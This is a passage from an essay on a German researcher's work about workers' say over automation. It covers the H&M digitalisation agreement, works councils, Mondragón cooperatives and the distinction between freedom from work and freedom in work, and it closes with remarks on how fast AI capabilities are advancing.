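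The clothing retailer H&M is the most useful case for an ordinary company, because its staff won a say in both strategy and technology. After industrial action, the union reached a digitalisation agreement covering all H&M's German shops. It ran from October 2022 to September 2025, according to *Digitalisierungstarifvertrag H & M Hennes & Mauritz* (2023), a copy of the text on the website of the metalworkers' union IG Metall. In its slides *Digitalisierung in deiner Hand* (2023) ("Digitalisation in your hands"), IG Metall complains that workers are usually left out of the dialogue in which technology develops, and lists contacts with employees at Amazon, Zara and Daimler.

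Under the agreement, the union and management have equal numbers of seats on a board that advises on matters such as how to combine shops with online sales. Works councils share decisions about every new technology in the shops, and staff test prototypes before they are introduced. New systems must also expand the skilled work at the core of the job. With self-service checkouts, for instance, machines take over tiring work at the till, and employees spend more time advising customers. This requirement protects the quality of the jobs better than their number, since a shop may need fewer advisers than it had cashiers. Frey and Gnisa published a profile of the agreement in 2026 with the Institute for Co-determination and Corporate Governance.

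They have also looked for ways to involve works councils earlier. In the 2024 article, Frey, Gnisa and Nierling suggest that councils hold scenario workshops and present the results at staff meetings, with paid time for participants and a binding agreement with management. This resembles the vision assessment Frey did as a doctoral student, except that employees do the assessing. In their 2026 paper in the journal *Futures*, which ITAS lists as *Co-determination as an anticipatory practice?*, Frey and Gnisa examine whether works councils can help to democratise the future.

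Research on ordinary companies gives Frey some support. Jirjahn and Kiess (2024), in *Does Employee Representation Foster Workplace Democracy?*, found that employees with a works council experience more democracy at work than those without one. *Strategic co-determination in business model development* (2026), a study of German car suppliers, found that employee representatives can play an active and useful part in redesigning a business under certain conditions. Stettes, in *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, is more sceptical. He used a 2022 survey by the employer-backed German Economic Institute, in which 56% of companies said that innovations often led to conflict over reorganisation. He found that works councils eased this conflict only in some circumstances, and he found no evidence that companies with employee representation digitalised more actively.

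The techniques from the cooperatives carry over fairly easily to private companies, many of which already have project teams in which workers advise engineers. But managers there have less reason to listen than those at Mondragón, where workers share in the profits and choose the people who appoint their managers. In an ordinary company, an employee who explains how she does her job may be helping the company to do without her. Frey and his colleagues propose that employees contribute their knowledge in return for guarantees on jobs and investment. This is sensible, but somebody has to enforce the guarantees, and the February 2026 issue of the magazine Mitbestimmung (2026) reports that fewer German workplaces now have works councils and collective agreements. Haipeter (2025), in *Current Trends of German Codetermination by Works Councils*, sees innovation alongside the erosion, but H&M and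 the car industry look more like exceptions than the start of a general trend.

### Freedom from work and freedom in work

In the March 2026 article in the journal *Prokla*, Frey, Gnisa and Isabelle Puccini, who advises works councils on technology, use these cases to reconsider what technology can do for workers. They distinguish freedom *from* work, which people gain when automation shortens their hours, from freedom *in* work, which they gain when technology gives them more control over what they do.

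They take an example of the second kind from the historian David Noble. In the 1950s, engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. They could program the machines centrally, which took skill and control away from machinists, or let a machinist make the first piece by hand and have the machine repeat it. Both methods automated production, but having the machine repeat a machinist's work would have left far more decisions on the shop floor.

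They think neither freedom can be complete. Care work and ecological damage limit how far automation can go. More control at work can backfire, because people may adopt the company's demands as their own and push themselves harder. More control can also make goods more expensive, as the couriers found. The aim of escaping work also conflicts with the aim of finding fulfilment in it.

Frey, Gnisa and Puccini therefore propose a third route, in which people decide together how to share out the work that remains. They borrow from the sociologist Georg Jochum the idea that emancipation means the freedom to choose one's own ties, since nobody can live without any. A society might automate some work faster and choose to leave some machines unused. It could also divide monotonous work evenly and shorten everyone's hours, so that everyone had time for something better. They accept that works councils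 and cooperatives can't manage this alone while markets and owners set the terms, and they call for a stronger industrial policy and more democracy in the wider economy.

This qualifies Frey's earlier hopes. In 2021, he and his co-authors stressed that robots should make society richer, and his TRANSFORM plan relied on heavy public investment in automation. By 2026, he treated faster automation as one option among several, which a democratic society may turn down. He still sees shorter hours at full pay as the way for employees to share in higher productivity.

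The third route's weakness is that a fair procedure can produce an unfair result. A majority might vote for cheap goods and leave the dull work to a minority. Mondragón's members came close to this when they discussed how to control staff in Latin America who would have no vote.

### What he says about AI

Frey has written little about AI. The description of his 2022 project refers to the "alleged rise of AI". By 2024, he and his colleagues treated self-learning systems as a real problem for works councils, and in 2026 they mentioned AI mainly as the latest inspiration for dreams of abundance. ITAS lists two talks from 2024, one on AI at work in general and the other on how employees can shape digital systems, but it does not name the speakers. Frey's published work does not address AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

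Frey's claim that automation has firm limits needs more support than he and his co-authors give it. On the technical side, they cite a 1983 article by Lisanne Bainbridge and a 2007 study of factory work. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so the limits no longer look firm for computer work. The claim is more convincing for the physical jobs he has in mind, because even an AI system that writes excellent code needs a capable robot to clear a jammed machine.

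AI can already do much of the paperwork and planning in care work, and it can keep up a conversation, but washing and lifting patients is harder to automate. Frey and his co-authors also cite the public's reluctance to automate care. That reluctance is probably strong when people could have a good nurse instead, but it may weaken when nobody is available, and Frey's own plan for a 30-hour week could leave Germany short of staff.

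The speed of AI development is a bigger problem for his research on workers' influence. The Mondragón software firm could let reluctant programmers keep their old methods as long as clients still ordered such work. Frey, Gnisa and Lopez first submitted their study in November 2024, before AI agents could do a day's programming on their own. A plan that members approve every four years, or an agreement that runs for three, may now be out of date long before it expires. Research is also slow. The Oxford Internet Institute is studying how German works councils affect the kind of AI that companies adopt, in a project that runs until September 2028.
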